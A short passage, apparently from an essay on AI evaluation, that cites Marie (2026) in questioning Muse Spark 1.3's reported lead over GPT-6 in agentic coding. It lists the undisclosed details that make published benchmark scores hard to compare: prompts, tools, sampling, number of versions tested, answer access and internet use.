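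Other missing details make published scores hard to compare. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) doubts the apparent lead of Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 over GPT-6 in agentic coding results published in early September 2026, because companies often say little about the prompts, tools, sampling and surrounding software behind their scores. Readers also need to know how many versions the developers tested, who had access to the answers, and whether the candidate could use the internet.
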